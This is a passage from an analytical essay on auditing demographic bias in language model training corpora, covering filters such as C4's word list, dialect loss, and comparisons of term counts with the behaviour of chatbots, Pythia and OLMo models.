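The classic example is C4, whose developers dropped every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without this filter. They sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

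They also used PMI to measure how strongly mentioning an identity was associated with a page's removal. The association was strongest for sexual orientations, including "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual". When they read a sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage. So the list removed a lot of the material it was meant to remove, but also a considerable amount of ordinary writing about gay people.

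*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the June 2026 audit of web filters, covers the same word list and three other filters: a list of slurs, the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The researchers looked for mentions of gender and world regions and calculated how often each filter flagged sentences containing them.

| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
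|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The researchers conclude that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, but for women and transgender people, their figures support this only for the C4 word list. That list also flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central America, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. The other three filters flagged mentions of men and women at similar rates, and the list of slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones. However, the Dolma classifier flagged 50.9% of the sentences about people questioning their gender, about twice its rate for men.

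According to the researchers, the percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't estimate how much text each group loses. If so, the four rates for each group should add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to only 77%, so the description or the figures must be incomplete. If the sentences were selected this way, even the comparison between groups is uncertain. A group whose sentences the other filters seldom flag would have a high rate for the word list, even if the list removed no more of its sentences than of any other group's.

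Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The Dolma classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how to examine a wart. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which the filters and other safety systems disagreed, so the share would probably be different in a random sample. Still, the result is a good reason to read what a filter removes before trusting the filter.

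### Counting before and after each filter

An audit of the finished corpus cannot show whether a group is rare because few people wrote about it or because a filter removed the text. The ROBBIE counts have this limitation, since Esiobu and colleagues counted Common Crawl after cleaning. Comparing the raw text with the final corpus helps, but it can hide filters that work in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

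| Stage | All documents | Documents with "lesbian" | Document frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled text | 10,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.20% |
| After a word list | 9,200,000 | 12,000 | 0.13% |
| After a quality filter | 4,600,000 | 9,000 | 0.20% |

The word list removed 40% of the documents with "lesbian" but only 8% of all documents. The quality filter then removed half of the remaining documents but only a quarter of those with "lesbian", perhaps because the word list had already removed the pages that the quality filter would have rejected. As a result, the document frequency of "lesbian" is the same at the beginning and the end, and an auditor who compared only those two stages would wrongly conclude that filtering had no effect.

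The auditor should therefore report, for each filter, the share of the group's documents it keeps and the share of all documents it keeps. Here the word list keeps 60% of the group's documents and 92% of all documents, while the quality filter keeps 75% and 50%. The auditor should also record the order of the filters, because each one works only on the documents left by the earlier ones.

### Writers who never name their group

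Counting terms at every stage still misses text that contains none of them. Many but not all African Americans speak African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. Someone who writes about her garden in this variety has no reason to mention that she is Black, so if a filter removes her page, the counts for "black" and "african-american" stay the same.

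Dodge and colleagues looked for such losses with a classifier, based on tweets and US census data, that estimates which variety of English a document is in. The C4 word list removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, extended this work to 12 corpora with the same classifier. They analysed eight corpora in full and took samples of the four largest. In all of them, African American Language made up a tiny share of the documents:

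| Corpus | Share classified as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu has the strictest filtering, since its developers kept only educational pages, and RedPajama-v2 has relatively little. The two versions of C4 allow a more direct comparison. The word list removed about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37% of those in African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604).

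These counts are probably too high. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts from C4. They confirmed features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the wrong matches were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. Applying the readers' results to all C4 documents with a probability above 50% suggests that the classifier was right about only 42% of them, approximately.

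The genuine matches were often poor examples of how people speak. The readers thought 51% of the C4 texts with these features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some seemed machine-written, and others were company posts imitating the style. About 12% of the documents classified as African American Language in C4 shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics. The readers also judged about a quarter of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which ones, so that figure deserves little weight.

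Deas and colleagues then ran 16 newer filters on pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with White Americans. The test used pages with a probability of at least 80%, the range in which the readers had confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 texts, so some of the filters may have been rejecting lists of search terms instead of a dialect. In a second test with more reliable sources, most filters gave conversation transcripts better scores than tweets or lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so relaxing the filters alone would not add much everyday speech.

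Researchers have used similar methods for national varieties of English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports an advantage for American English in both pretraining and later training data. The location of a website's server is a rougher guide to who wrote its text. Dodge and colleagues found that the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages in a sample of C4, and that Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many pages as the United States. But many websites use servers abroad, so the Nigerian figure probably understates how much Nigerians wrote.

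Some writers describe themselves on a different page from the one that ends up in the corpus. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites and paired each with another page from the same site. This let them test ten filters on ordinary pages whose writers' jobs or locations they knew.

One filter, modelled on GPT-3's quality classifier, scores pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. When Lucy and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, they removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. A filter meant to keep only English was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe, partly because some pages were in more than one language and partly because the software mistook foreign names for another language. Lucy and colleagues did not examine race or gender,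 because people state them less often on such pages and guessing would risk mislabelling people.

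## Comparing corpus figures with a model trained on other data

The last step of an audit compares the figures for the text with a model's behaviour. Esiobu and colleagues did this for two chatbots, Microsoft's DialoGPT and Meta's BlenderBot 2.0. They compared the standard deviations of their term counts within each axis with bias scores for both chatbots from the paper in which Smith and colleagues introduced the HolisticBias list. If uneven mention in training text leads a model to treat groups unevenly, an axis with a larger standard deviation should also have a higher bias score.

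### What the bias scores measure

Smith and colleagues measured how much the tone of a chatbot's replies changes with the group that a user mentions:

1. They put each descriptor, with a noun for a person, into 26 sentence patterns and collected at least 240,000 replies from each chatbot.
2. Wherever the descriptor appeared in a reply, they replaced it with "left-handed", so that the word itself could not affect the next step.
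3. A classifier gave each reply a probability for each of 217 styles, such as "Sympathetic", "Curious" or "Hateful".
4. They averaged these probabilities over all replies to the same descriptor in the same pattern.
5. For each style, they calculated the variance of the averages across descriptors. They added up the variances of all the styles and averaged the totals over the patterns.

With p(t, s, d) for the average probability of style s in replies to descriptor d in pattern t, and T for the number of patterns, the score is

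(1 ÷ T) × Σₜ Σₛ Var(p(t, s, d))

where Var is the variance over the descriptors. The published scores are 1,000 times this figure.

In an invented example, an axis has only three descriptors, "Buddhist", "Catholic" and "atheist". In one pattern, the average probability that a reply is curious is 10% for "Buddhist" and 4% for each of the others. The mean is 6%, the squared differences from it are 0.0016, 0.0004 and 0.0004, and their average is 0.0008. Curiosity therefore adds 0.8 to the published score for that pattern.

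The score would be the same if Catholics, rather than Buddhists, got the curious replies, and it would be zero for a chatbot that insulted everyone equally. Smith and colleagues define bias as any difference between groups and accept that some differences are harmless. In the larger version of BlenderBot 2.0 (about 3 billion parameters), styles related to sympathy account for 31% of the overall score. For example, the chatbot told a user who was hard of hearing that it was sorry to hear that.

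Part of the score may be unrelated to groups. The eight supposed nonsense words on the list score 5.46 for BlenderBot 2.0, more than religion (5.40) or age (4.28). For DialoGPT they score 2.11, slightly less than religion (2.20). These scores may reflect odd replies to unfamiliar words. Each average also comes from only about 16 replies, so chance alone makes the averages differ and adds to the variance.

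### The comparison over four axes

The first four columns of figures come from Esiobu and colleagues. The last column gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for the ten most common terms.

| Axis | DialoGPT bias | BlenderBot 2.0 bias | Standard deviation, top ten | Standard deviation, all terms | Coefficient of variation, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
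| Gender and sex | 2.61 | 7.47 | 0.0122 | 0.0055 | 1.46 |
| Race and ethnicity | 3.09 | 5.78 | 0.0309 | 0.0214 | 1.06 |
| Religion | 2.20 | 5.40 | 0.0109 | 0.0073 | 0.78 |
| Age | 2.31 | 4.28 | 0.0474 | 0.0254 | 1.00 |

Esiobu and colleagues found no strong relation between the standard deviations and the bias scores. Age has by far the largest standard deviation but the lowest bias score for BlenderBot 2.0. They also warned that the corpora they counted do not match those used to train the chatbots, so the standard deviations and bias scores cannot be compared directly.

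That warning is in the appendix. The main text reports only that they found no strong evidence that model biases "immediately reflect term frequency", and refers readers to the appendix for more. The comparison supports neither that statement nor the suggestion in their conclusions that the rarity of terms for gender and sex minorities may strengthen bias against LGBTQ+ people.

### What the two chatbots learned from

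Both chatbots learned mainly from Reddit comments, which are not among the four ROBBIE corpora. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a training set of 147 million exchanges from comment threads posted between 2005 and 2017. It contains 1.8 billion words, or about 12 per exchange. With documents this short, even a common descriptor would have a very low document frequency.

Smith and colleagues name a public archive of Reddit posts as BlenderBot 2.0's pretraining text. The first BlenderBot learned from 1.5 billion Reddit comment threads, according to *Just Say No* (2021), a study of how chatbots respond to offensive remarks. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) reports that the second version trained on the same tasks as the first, plus others that taught it to search the internet. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022), a study of the chatbot's weaknesses, lists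 two added datasets, one of chats that continue over several sessions and one of 9,633 conversations in which one person could use a search engine. Komeili, Shuster and Weston collected the second dataset from paid volunteers online for *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (2021).

Common Crawl is used in this work mainly as a source of pages that models can look up before replying. Komeili and colleagues stored about 109 million of its English pages for this purpose. The pages give a model facts for a particular conversation, whereas pretraining shapes all its replies. The lookup also seems to matter little for bias. When Smith and colleagues turned off internet search, the overall score of BlenderBot 2.0 changed only from 8.89 to 9.01.

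The two studies also used different versions of the HolisticBias list. Three of the ten most common gender and sex terms in the counts ("lgbt", "lgbtq" and "stud") are not on the gender and sex axis in the first version, so they did not contribute to that axis's bias scores.

Esiobu and colleagues could have compared their counts with results from LLaMA, an earlier Meta model that they tested for bias on each axis. They cite the LLaMA paper as a source for their Common Crawl text. LLaMA was trained on other sources too, but its training text would have been much closer to the text they counted than Reddit comments are.

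### Why the result is neither a link nor the absence of one

The ROBBIE comparison cannot show whether uneven mention causes bias. If it does, the chatbots would reflect the imbalance in Reddit comments, which counts of web pages could easily miss. A correlation with web pages could also appear without any causal effect, because the habits of English speakers influence the web, Reddit and the conversations used for later training.

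The comparison also has too few data points, one for each of four axes. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order. For four items, it is 1 − (sum of squared rank differences ÷ 10). From highest to lowest, the axes rank gender, race, religion, age by BlenderBot 2.0's bias scores and age, race, gender, religion by the top-ten standard deviations. The ranks differ by 2 for gender, 0 for race, 1 for religion and 3 for age. The squares of these differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4.

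Other measures of imbalance give very different answers:

| Measure of imbalance in the corpora | Rank correlation with DialoGPT's bias | Rank correlation with BlenderBot 2.0's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, top ten terms | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Standard deviation, all terms | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Coefficient of variation, top ten terms | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Coefficient of variation, all terms | +0.4 | +0.4 |

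With only four axes, correlations of +0.8 and −0.8 are both weak evidence, though an auditor could report the first to argue that imbalance causes bias or the second to argue the opposite. Four axes can come in 24 orders, and 4 of them give a correlation of +0.8 or higher, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. Even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would turn up by chance one time in twelve, more often than the 5% that researchers usually allow.

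Smith and colleagues published scores for 12 axes, not counting the nonsense words. A correlation of about 0.6 between these scores and the 12 corpus standard deviations would be enough to stand out from chance. But the rank correlation between the scores for DialoGPT and BlenderBot 2.0 is only 0.18. Nationality, for example, has the second-highest score for DialoGPT and the lowest for BlenderBot 2.0. No single set of corpus figures could match both rankings closely, even though both chatbots were trained on Reddit.

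### Counts and bias scores measure different things

A better-matched corpus would still leave a problem, because the two figures weight the terms differently. "Female" and "male" dominate the standard deviation for gender and sex, but in the bias score they are two of 46 descriptors, and "neutrois" counts as much as either.

This may explain the odd result for age. The standard deviation is high mainly because of "old" and "young". The bias score may be low because more than half of the age terms are exact ages, and a chatbot is unlikely to answer a 45-year-old differently from a 50-year-old. If so, both figures mostly reflect the choice of terms.

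Comparing individual terms avoids some of this and gives hundreds of data points. Smith and colleagues did so for BlenderBot 2.0, using its own pretraining text, and found that few common terms drew confused replies. But whatever their frequency, terms for gender and sex tended to draw more curiosity and confusion than other terms, and terms for body type tended to draw less, so frequency was at most part of the explanation even though the text was the model's own.

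### How a corpus can fail to match

A corpus can differ from a model's training text in at least six ways, which affect the comparison differently.

| Mismatch | Example | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Other sources | The auditor counts web pages, but the model learned from Reddit | Any group's frequency may be too high or too low, and the direction is unknown |
| Other filters | The developer removed offensive text that remains in the counted corpus | The count is too high for groups whose mentions the filter tends to remove, and it includes hostile passages that the model did not learn from |
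| Another date | The model's text ends in 2017, but the counted corpus is newer | The count overstates the model's exposure to recent terms |
| Other mixing weights | The developer used an encyclopedia five times | The figure for each source is right, but the average is wrong |
| Starting weights from an earlier model | The developer continued training an existing model | The count omits the earlier model's training text, so a term that seems rare may be familiar to the model |
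| Later post-training | The developer tuned the model to answer politely | The model's behaviour changes but the count does not, so a real link may disappear or a false one appear |

DialoGPT is an example of several of these. Zhang and colleagues dropped exchanges whose replies contained phrases from a large blocklist of offensive language, and left out many Reddit communities likely to contain such language. They trained some versions from scratch and others from GPT-2, an OpenAI model already trained on web text. Smith and colleagues then tested a copy that had been trained further on a set of conversations.

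Wrong mixing weights are the easiest problem to fix, because an auditor who learns the right ones can recalculate the average without recounting the terms. A different date probably matters little for "he" and "she" but a lot for a term such as "Latinx", which became common only recently. For post-training, the best remedy is to test the base model, if the developer has released it.

Post-training can have a large effect. Smith and colleagues tuned BlenderBot 2.0 to reply in more similar styles to different groups. Its score fell by 27% for religion but only 9% for nationality, although the pretraining text was unchanged.

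The choice of sources also appears to matter. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on a new collection of healthcare text with models trained on two general web corpora. When deciding on opioid prescriptions, the models trained on healthcare text prescribed too much for some ethnic groups, including American Indians and Alaska Natives, and too little for the elderly. The models trained on the web corpora showed different patterns, so counts from web text would have been a poor guide to how the healthcare models prescribed.

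### A substitute for GPT-4's training text

Auditors of commercial models usually have to count terms in text other than the model's own training data. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether training text could explain why GPT-4 associates certain diseases with certain races. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training text, so the study used RedPajama, a 1.2-trillion-token open imitation of LLaMA's training data.

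They searched for 18 diseases and counted the race and gender terms within a 100-word window around each mention. Only about 8% of the disease mentions had a race term nearby, and 43% had a gender term. Of the race terms, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population, and 7.9% referred to Hispanic people, who make up almost 19%. Some of the matches for "black" must refer to the colour, since the search used only keywords.

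Hansen and colleagues then compared these shares with estimates of real disease rates and with patient descriptions that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. The text and GPT-4's descriptions differed from the estimated rates in the same direction in some cases and in opposite directions in others. For example, Black people were somewhat over-represented in passages about hypertension and far more so in GPT-4's descriptions, while Hispanic people were under-represented near mentions of tuberculosis in the text but over-represented in GPT-4's tuberculosis cases.

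The researchers call the results mixed. They suggest that a model may learn strong associations from a small part of its text, or may connect race with illness through a third idea, such as poverty. Two simpler explanations are also possible. GPT-4's real training text may cover tuberculosis differently than RedPajama does, or post-training may have changed the model's answers. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does show that the imbalance exists in a widely used corpus and, independently, that GPT-4's output differs from real disease rates.

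### Models with and without the counted text

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) used a stronger design in *Cross-Care*. They counted how often terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders appear near mentions of 89 diseases in the Pile. They then tested Pythia and Mamba, which were trained only on the Pile, and Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, which were trained on other mixtures of text.

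For each disease, the researchers measured the probability a model assigned to sentences saying that patients with the disease usually belong to a certain group. They ranked the groups by the average over ten wordings. They then compared this ranking with the corpus counts and, for the 15 diseases with usable official data, with actual US rates. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of groups in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Six groups form 15 pairs, so a ranking with 10 pairs in the same order and 5 reversed has a tau of 0.33.

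Even for Pythia and Mamba, the counts were a weak guide:

- The white group had the highest count for 87 of the 89 diseases. The models usually put either the Black or the white group first, and their first choice generally agreed poorly with the counts.
- Indigenous people were second from last in the counts for 86 diseases, but the models put Hispanic people there for almost all of them.
- Pacific Islanders came last in both.
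- For gender, larger models followed the counts less closely than smaller ones.

Pythia's and Mamba's rankings had almost no correlation with real disease rates and usually agreed better with the counts from the Pile, especially for gender. This is some evidence that the models learned their associations from the text, but it is weaker than one of the paper's summaries suggests. That summary describes the models' output as aligned with the counts regardless of model size or design.

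Part of the agreement may come from the words themselves. A language model gives a lower probability to a rare phrase such as "Pacific Islander" in almost any sentence, whatever the disease. The count for "white" also includes mentions of white blood cells. Chen and colleagues tried software that could tell these meanings apart, but it was too slow to run on the whole corpus.

We can learn less about the Pile from the results for the other models, because Chen and colleagues mainly compared these models with real disease rates. None of them had a tau above 0.33, and the median was −0.05, so their rankings matched the real rates poorly. To find out whether training on the Pile makes a model resemble it, Chen and colleagues would also have to compare Llama's rankings with the Pile counts. If Llama's rankings matched the counts as well as Pythia's do, the match would probably come from patterns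 common to most English text.

Their results for post-training are more useful. In English, every method applied to the largest Llama 2 model made it favour women over men more often and favour Black people less often. Two methods, training on example answers and training on preferred answers, left the order of the racial groups nearly unchanged. The order changed noticeably in the official chat version, which Meta trained with human feedback, and in a version trained on extra medical text. An auditor who tested only the chat version would therefore mistake some effects of post-training for effects of the pretraining text.

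### What a substitute corpus can support

The case for using an open corpus as a proxy is mostly practical. People affected by a model have good reason to ask what its training text contains, even when that text is secret. Much of it probably comes from the same public web as the open corpora, so a rough count from those corpora is better than none, provided the conclusions are modest.

A proxy corpus can support claims about itself, such as that RedPajama often mentions Black people near diseases. It can also support conditional claims about a secret corpus. If a model was trained mainly on ordinary English web pages and encyclopedias, "he" almost certainly appears in more of its training documents than "she", because it does in all four ROBBIE corpora. A proxy can also suggest tests. For example, the RedPajama figures are a reason to check whether a model describes too many patients as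 Black, and the result of that test is valid whatever the model was trained on.

A proxy corpus cannot show that the model's secret training corpus caused a bias or had no part in it. It also cannot give exact percentages for the secret text.

Before relying on a proxy, an auditor should check how much the result depends on the choice of corpus, which the ROBBIE tables make possible. For each corpus, the next table gives the coefficient of variation of the same ten terms per axis, and the rank correlation between these coefficients and BlenderBot 2.0's bias scores across the four axes.

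| Corpus | Gender and sex | Race and ethnicity | Age | Religion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 1.47 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.78 | +0.8 |
| OpenWebText2 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.81 | +0.8 |
| Wikipedia (English) | 1.68 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 | +0.4 |
| HackerNews | 1.61 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.15 | +0.4 |

Gender and sex is the most uneven axis in every corpus and religion is the least uneven, so both findings may well hold for similar text elsewhere. The order of race and age differs between corpora, and this difference alone halves the correlation. HackerNews is the only discussion site of the four and perhaps the closest to Reddit, but it is among the corpora with the lower correlation.

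A second test is to find the mix at which a finding would reverse. "Female" leads "male" by 0.79 percentage points in Common Crawl and trails it by 0.11 in HackerNews. HackerNews would have to supply about 88% of the documents in a mix of the two for the terms to be level, so this order is fairly unlikely to reverse. "Catholic" leads "muslim" by 0.46 points in Common Crawl and trails it by 0.68 in OpenWebText2, so the order would reverse in a mix with just over 40% OpenWebText2. The summaries of training content that EU rules require may help an auditor judge which mixes are plausible. Neither test covers sources missing from all the proxies, such as licensed books.

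Term lists need a similar check. The white group leads for almost every disease in the Pile, while Black people have the largest share in RedPajama. The two research teams shared several members and used similar methods, but searched for different diseases with different keywords. The reversal could come from the corpora or the lists, and running both lists on both corpora would show which. Such recounts take much less work with Infini-gram, a public search tool that has indexed several large corpora and that Chen and colleagues used to check their counts.

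The most direct test uses an open model in place of the one whose training data is undisclosed. An auditor could compare Pythia's behaviour with counts from the Pile, its training corpus, and then with counts from RedPajama, as if the Pile were unavailable. If the RedPajama counts predict its behaviour about as well, little is lost by using a proxy of that kind, at least for models like Pythia. If they do much worse, the auditor can estimate how much of the relationship between training text and behaviour can be missed by using a mismatched corpus.

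## Comparing corpus figures with a model trained on the same data

Some developers release all the data they trained a model on, so auditors can count terms in the text the model learned from. The ROBBIE comparison was weaker because it used a substitute for that text. In one model with released data, the model's behaviour corresponded closely to the text after pretraining, but much less after post-training. Other researchers have edited the text and retrained part of the model to see what changes.

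### What a matched design needs

Pythia is a family of 16 open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built it to study how training shapes a model. They argue that this kind of research needs public models and data, a known training order, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that researchers can match to the exact text the model had seen by then. Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model.

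Testing several checkpoints and model sizes is useful because a link between term counts and behaviour may appear only late in training or only in larger models. Biderman and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on arithmetic and factual questions with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text. They found a correlation only after about 45% of training, and mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

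The auditor also needs to know how much of the corpus the model used. The Pile contains 334 billion tokens, but each Pythia model trained on only 300 billion. Half of the models used the original Pile and left out about a tenth of it. The other half used a version without near-duplicates, which has 207 billion tokens, so they trained on almost half of it twice. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge researchers to count terms with the software that fed the text to the models, not in the corpus files.

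The figures for the text and the model must also describe the same groups. If an auditor counts the word "Buddhist", the tests of the model should use that word too. A test based on typical Buddhist names would measure something else.

### Counting inside training batches

A model is trained on text in sequences of fixed length, so longer documents are split across several sequences. Pythia's sequences have 2,048 tokens, so an average book from Dolma would fill about 52. A word in the first chapter and a word in the last would never appear in the same sequence, but a whole-document count would treat them as co-occurring.

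In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched for about 10,000 terms in the sequences that an OLMo model had trained on, roughly 2 trillion tokens. The search took about a day on 900 processors. To measure how much the counts differed, they compared the results with whole-document counts from Elazar and colleagues' search tool.

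The two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.99, and the best-fitting line between them had a slope of 0.94. A pair of terms that co-occurs in 1,000 documents therefore co-occurs in about 940 training sequences, so the whole-document count is about 6% too high.

This is a small error compared with the others in a typical audit. However, Merullo and colleagues counted related pairs, such as "France" and "Paris", which writers often put close together. The error may be larger for a demographic term and an unrelated word, especially in a corpus of books. Auditors who count within sentences mostly avoid this error.

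### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo 7B

Thaler and colleagues compared their occupation counts from Dolma with the behaviour of OLMo 7B, a model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from that corpus. For each of 220 occupations, they counted gendered terms in the sentences that name the occupation, using up to 100,000 documents. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

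They then tested the base model and two post-trained versions. The SFT version had learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the Instruct version had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Each model responded to 23 prompts per occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber". They collected 50 responses per prompt at each of four randomness settings, for more than 3 million in total.

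Thaler and colleagues counted a response as male or female only if all its gendered terms were for that gender, and discarded responses with terms for both genders or for neither.

To see whether a model exaggerates the imbalance in its training text, they used a measure of amplification:

(1 ÷ n) × Σ (G − T)

T is women's share of the gendered mentions of an occupation in the text, G is women's share of the gendered responses about it, and n is the number of occupations.

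In an invented example, the sampled sentences about opticians contain 1,000 gendered terms, of which 300 are female, so T is 30%. Of the base model's 4,600 responses about opticians, 2,000 contain terms for only one gender, and 440 of those are about women, so G is 22%. The difference, G − T, is 22 − 30 = −8 percentage points.

A negative result means women are rarer in the responses than in the training text. Because women were already in the minority for most occupations, it usually also means the imbalance grew. Thaler and colleagues call a negative result "de-amplification" for women but elsewhere describe the same finding as amplified bias.

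The table gives their results for five of the 22 sectors, in percentage points.

| Sector | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Published average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

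Cleaning is the only sector in which the base model mentioned women more often than Dolma does. Thaler and colleagues still found a strong correlation between women's shares in Dolma and in the base model's responses. These results are compatible because a model that lowered women's share by ten points for every occupation would have a perfect correlation with its training text and an amplification of −10.

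Some of the amplification may come from how the responses were scored. Suppose 30% of gendered terms are female in both the training text and the model's responses, and each response contains two such terms, chosen independently. Then 9% of responses have two female terms and 49% have two male terms. When the mixed responses are excluded, the female share is 9 ÷ 58, or about 16%. The real effect must be much smaller, because most gendered terms in a short passage refer to the same person.

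### What post-training changed in OLMo 7B

The correlation with Dolma was only moderate to low for the two post-trained versions, and women's share rose in almost every sector. The Instruct version generated text mostly about women in most occupations.

A measure of distance from an even split would hide this reversal. Dolma and the Instruct version both have an average total variation distance of 0.25, but Dolma leans towards men and the Instruct version leans towards women. Auditors who use such a measure should also report the direction of the imbalance.

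Thaler and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data. In the examples used for fine-tuning, 61% of the gendered mentions of occupations were male and 39% female, a more even split than in Dolma. This fits the overall rise in women's share, but not the results for individual sectors. Mentions of installation and repair occupations were 52% female in these examples, yet this was the only sector in which the SFT version still mentioned women less often than Dolma. Computing and mathematics had the highest male share of any sector (72%), but the SFT version raised women's share there by 18.5 points.

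The preference data may explain more. The preferred answers had an average gender imbalance of 12.8%, compared with 20.4% for the rejected ones. Preference training makes a model more likely to write like the preferred answers and less likely to write like the rejected ones, so this difference could push it towards mentioning women even though both sets mention men more.

The prompts also differed between models. The base model had to continue unfinished sentences, while the other two answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". Thaler and colleagues had little choice, because a base model seldom follows instructions well, but the prompts may explain some of the difference between its results and the others'.

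### A rise in female characters that the counts did not predict

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through three stages of post-training. The model wrote short stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that gave each person's occupation and education but not their gender.

They collected 2,400 stories from the base model and from each later stage. A second model classified the main character as a man or a woman from names, pronouns and other clues. It was correct for 90.5% of similar stories whose prompts had stated the gender.

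Characters were more likely to be women after post-training. The study reports this increase as an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of stories about women divided by the number about men. The last two columns show what each ratio would mean for an occupation in which 50% or 20% of the base model's characters were women.

| Stage | Odds compared with the base model | 95% interval | Share of women if it was 50% | Share of women if it was 20% |
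|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% | 37% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% | 44% |

All three stages are clearly above the base model, but their intervals overlap a great deal, so most of the change may have come from fine-tuning, with little or nothing added later. Occupation still had the largest effect. The odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

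Gadhia and colleagues then counted terms in the fine-tuning data, about 2.1 million pairs of requests and answers. They found 2,412,130 female-coded tokens and 2,239,724 male-coded ones, or 7.7% more female-coded tokens. If the model copied this balance, 52% of its characters would be women, which would be almost no change. The mentions of most of the 15 occupations were predominantly male, which would suggest a decrease in female characters rather than the increase that occurred.

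One likely reason is that most of the data has little to do with the test. Suppose that 2,000 of the 2.1 million examples ask for a story about an invented worker, and that each answer contains ten gendered words, nine of them female. These examples would supply less than half a percent of all the gendered words, so they would barely affect the total. But they most resemble the test, and could easily influence the model's stories more than the rest of the data does.

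The occupation count also covers only users' requests, whereas fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the answers. A request that mentions a male engineer may have an answer about a woman or about no particular person.

The later stages are even harder to audit by counting. Preference training depends on the difference between the better and the worse answer, so a count would have to compare the two. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers to tasks that a program can check, and correct answers earn a reward. The training set contains the tasks but not these answers, so an auditor would need a record of them from the training run. Gadhia and colleagues counted neither the preference data nor the pretraining text.

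The prompts also changed after the base model. The base model continued a passage ending with words such as "The carpenter is", while the later versions followed an instruction. This could explain part of the first jump, but not the differences between the later stages, which all used the same prompts.

Even before post-training, OLMo 3 wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest in nearly all of 84 occupations. Thaler and colleagues found the opposite for most occupations in the older OLMo 7B. Both kinds of prompt invited OLMo 3 to fill in details such as a name and gender, which may help explain the difference. The two models also learned from different text, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

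The study shows that simple totals for the fine-tuning data predict the model's behaviour poorly. The data could still have influenced that behaviour, since a more selective count might have predicted the change.

### Clinical notes and ClinicalBERT

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* reaches the stronger conclusion that a model's bias comes mostly from the model rather than its data. ClinicalBERT is a small model that predicts a hidden word from the words on either side of it. Its training text includes MIMIC-III, a collection of records from a hospital in Boston.

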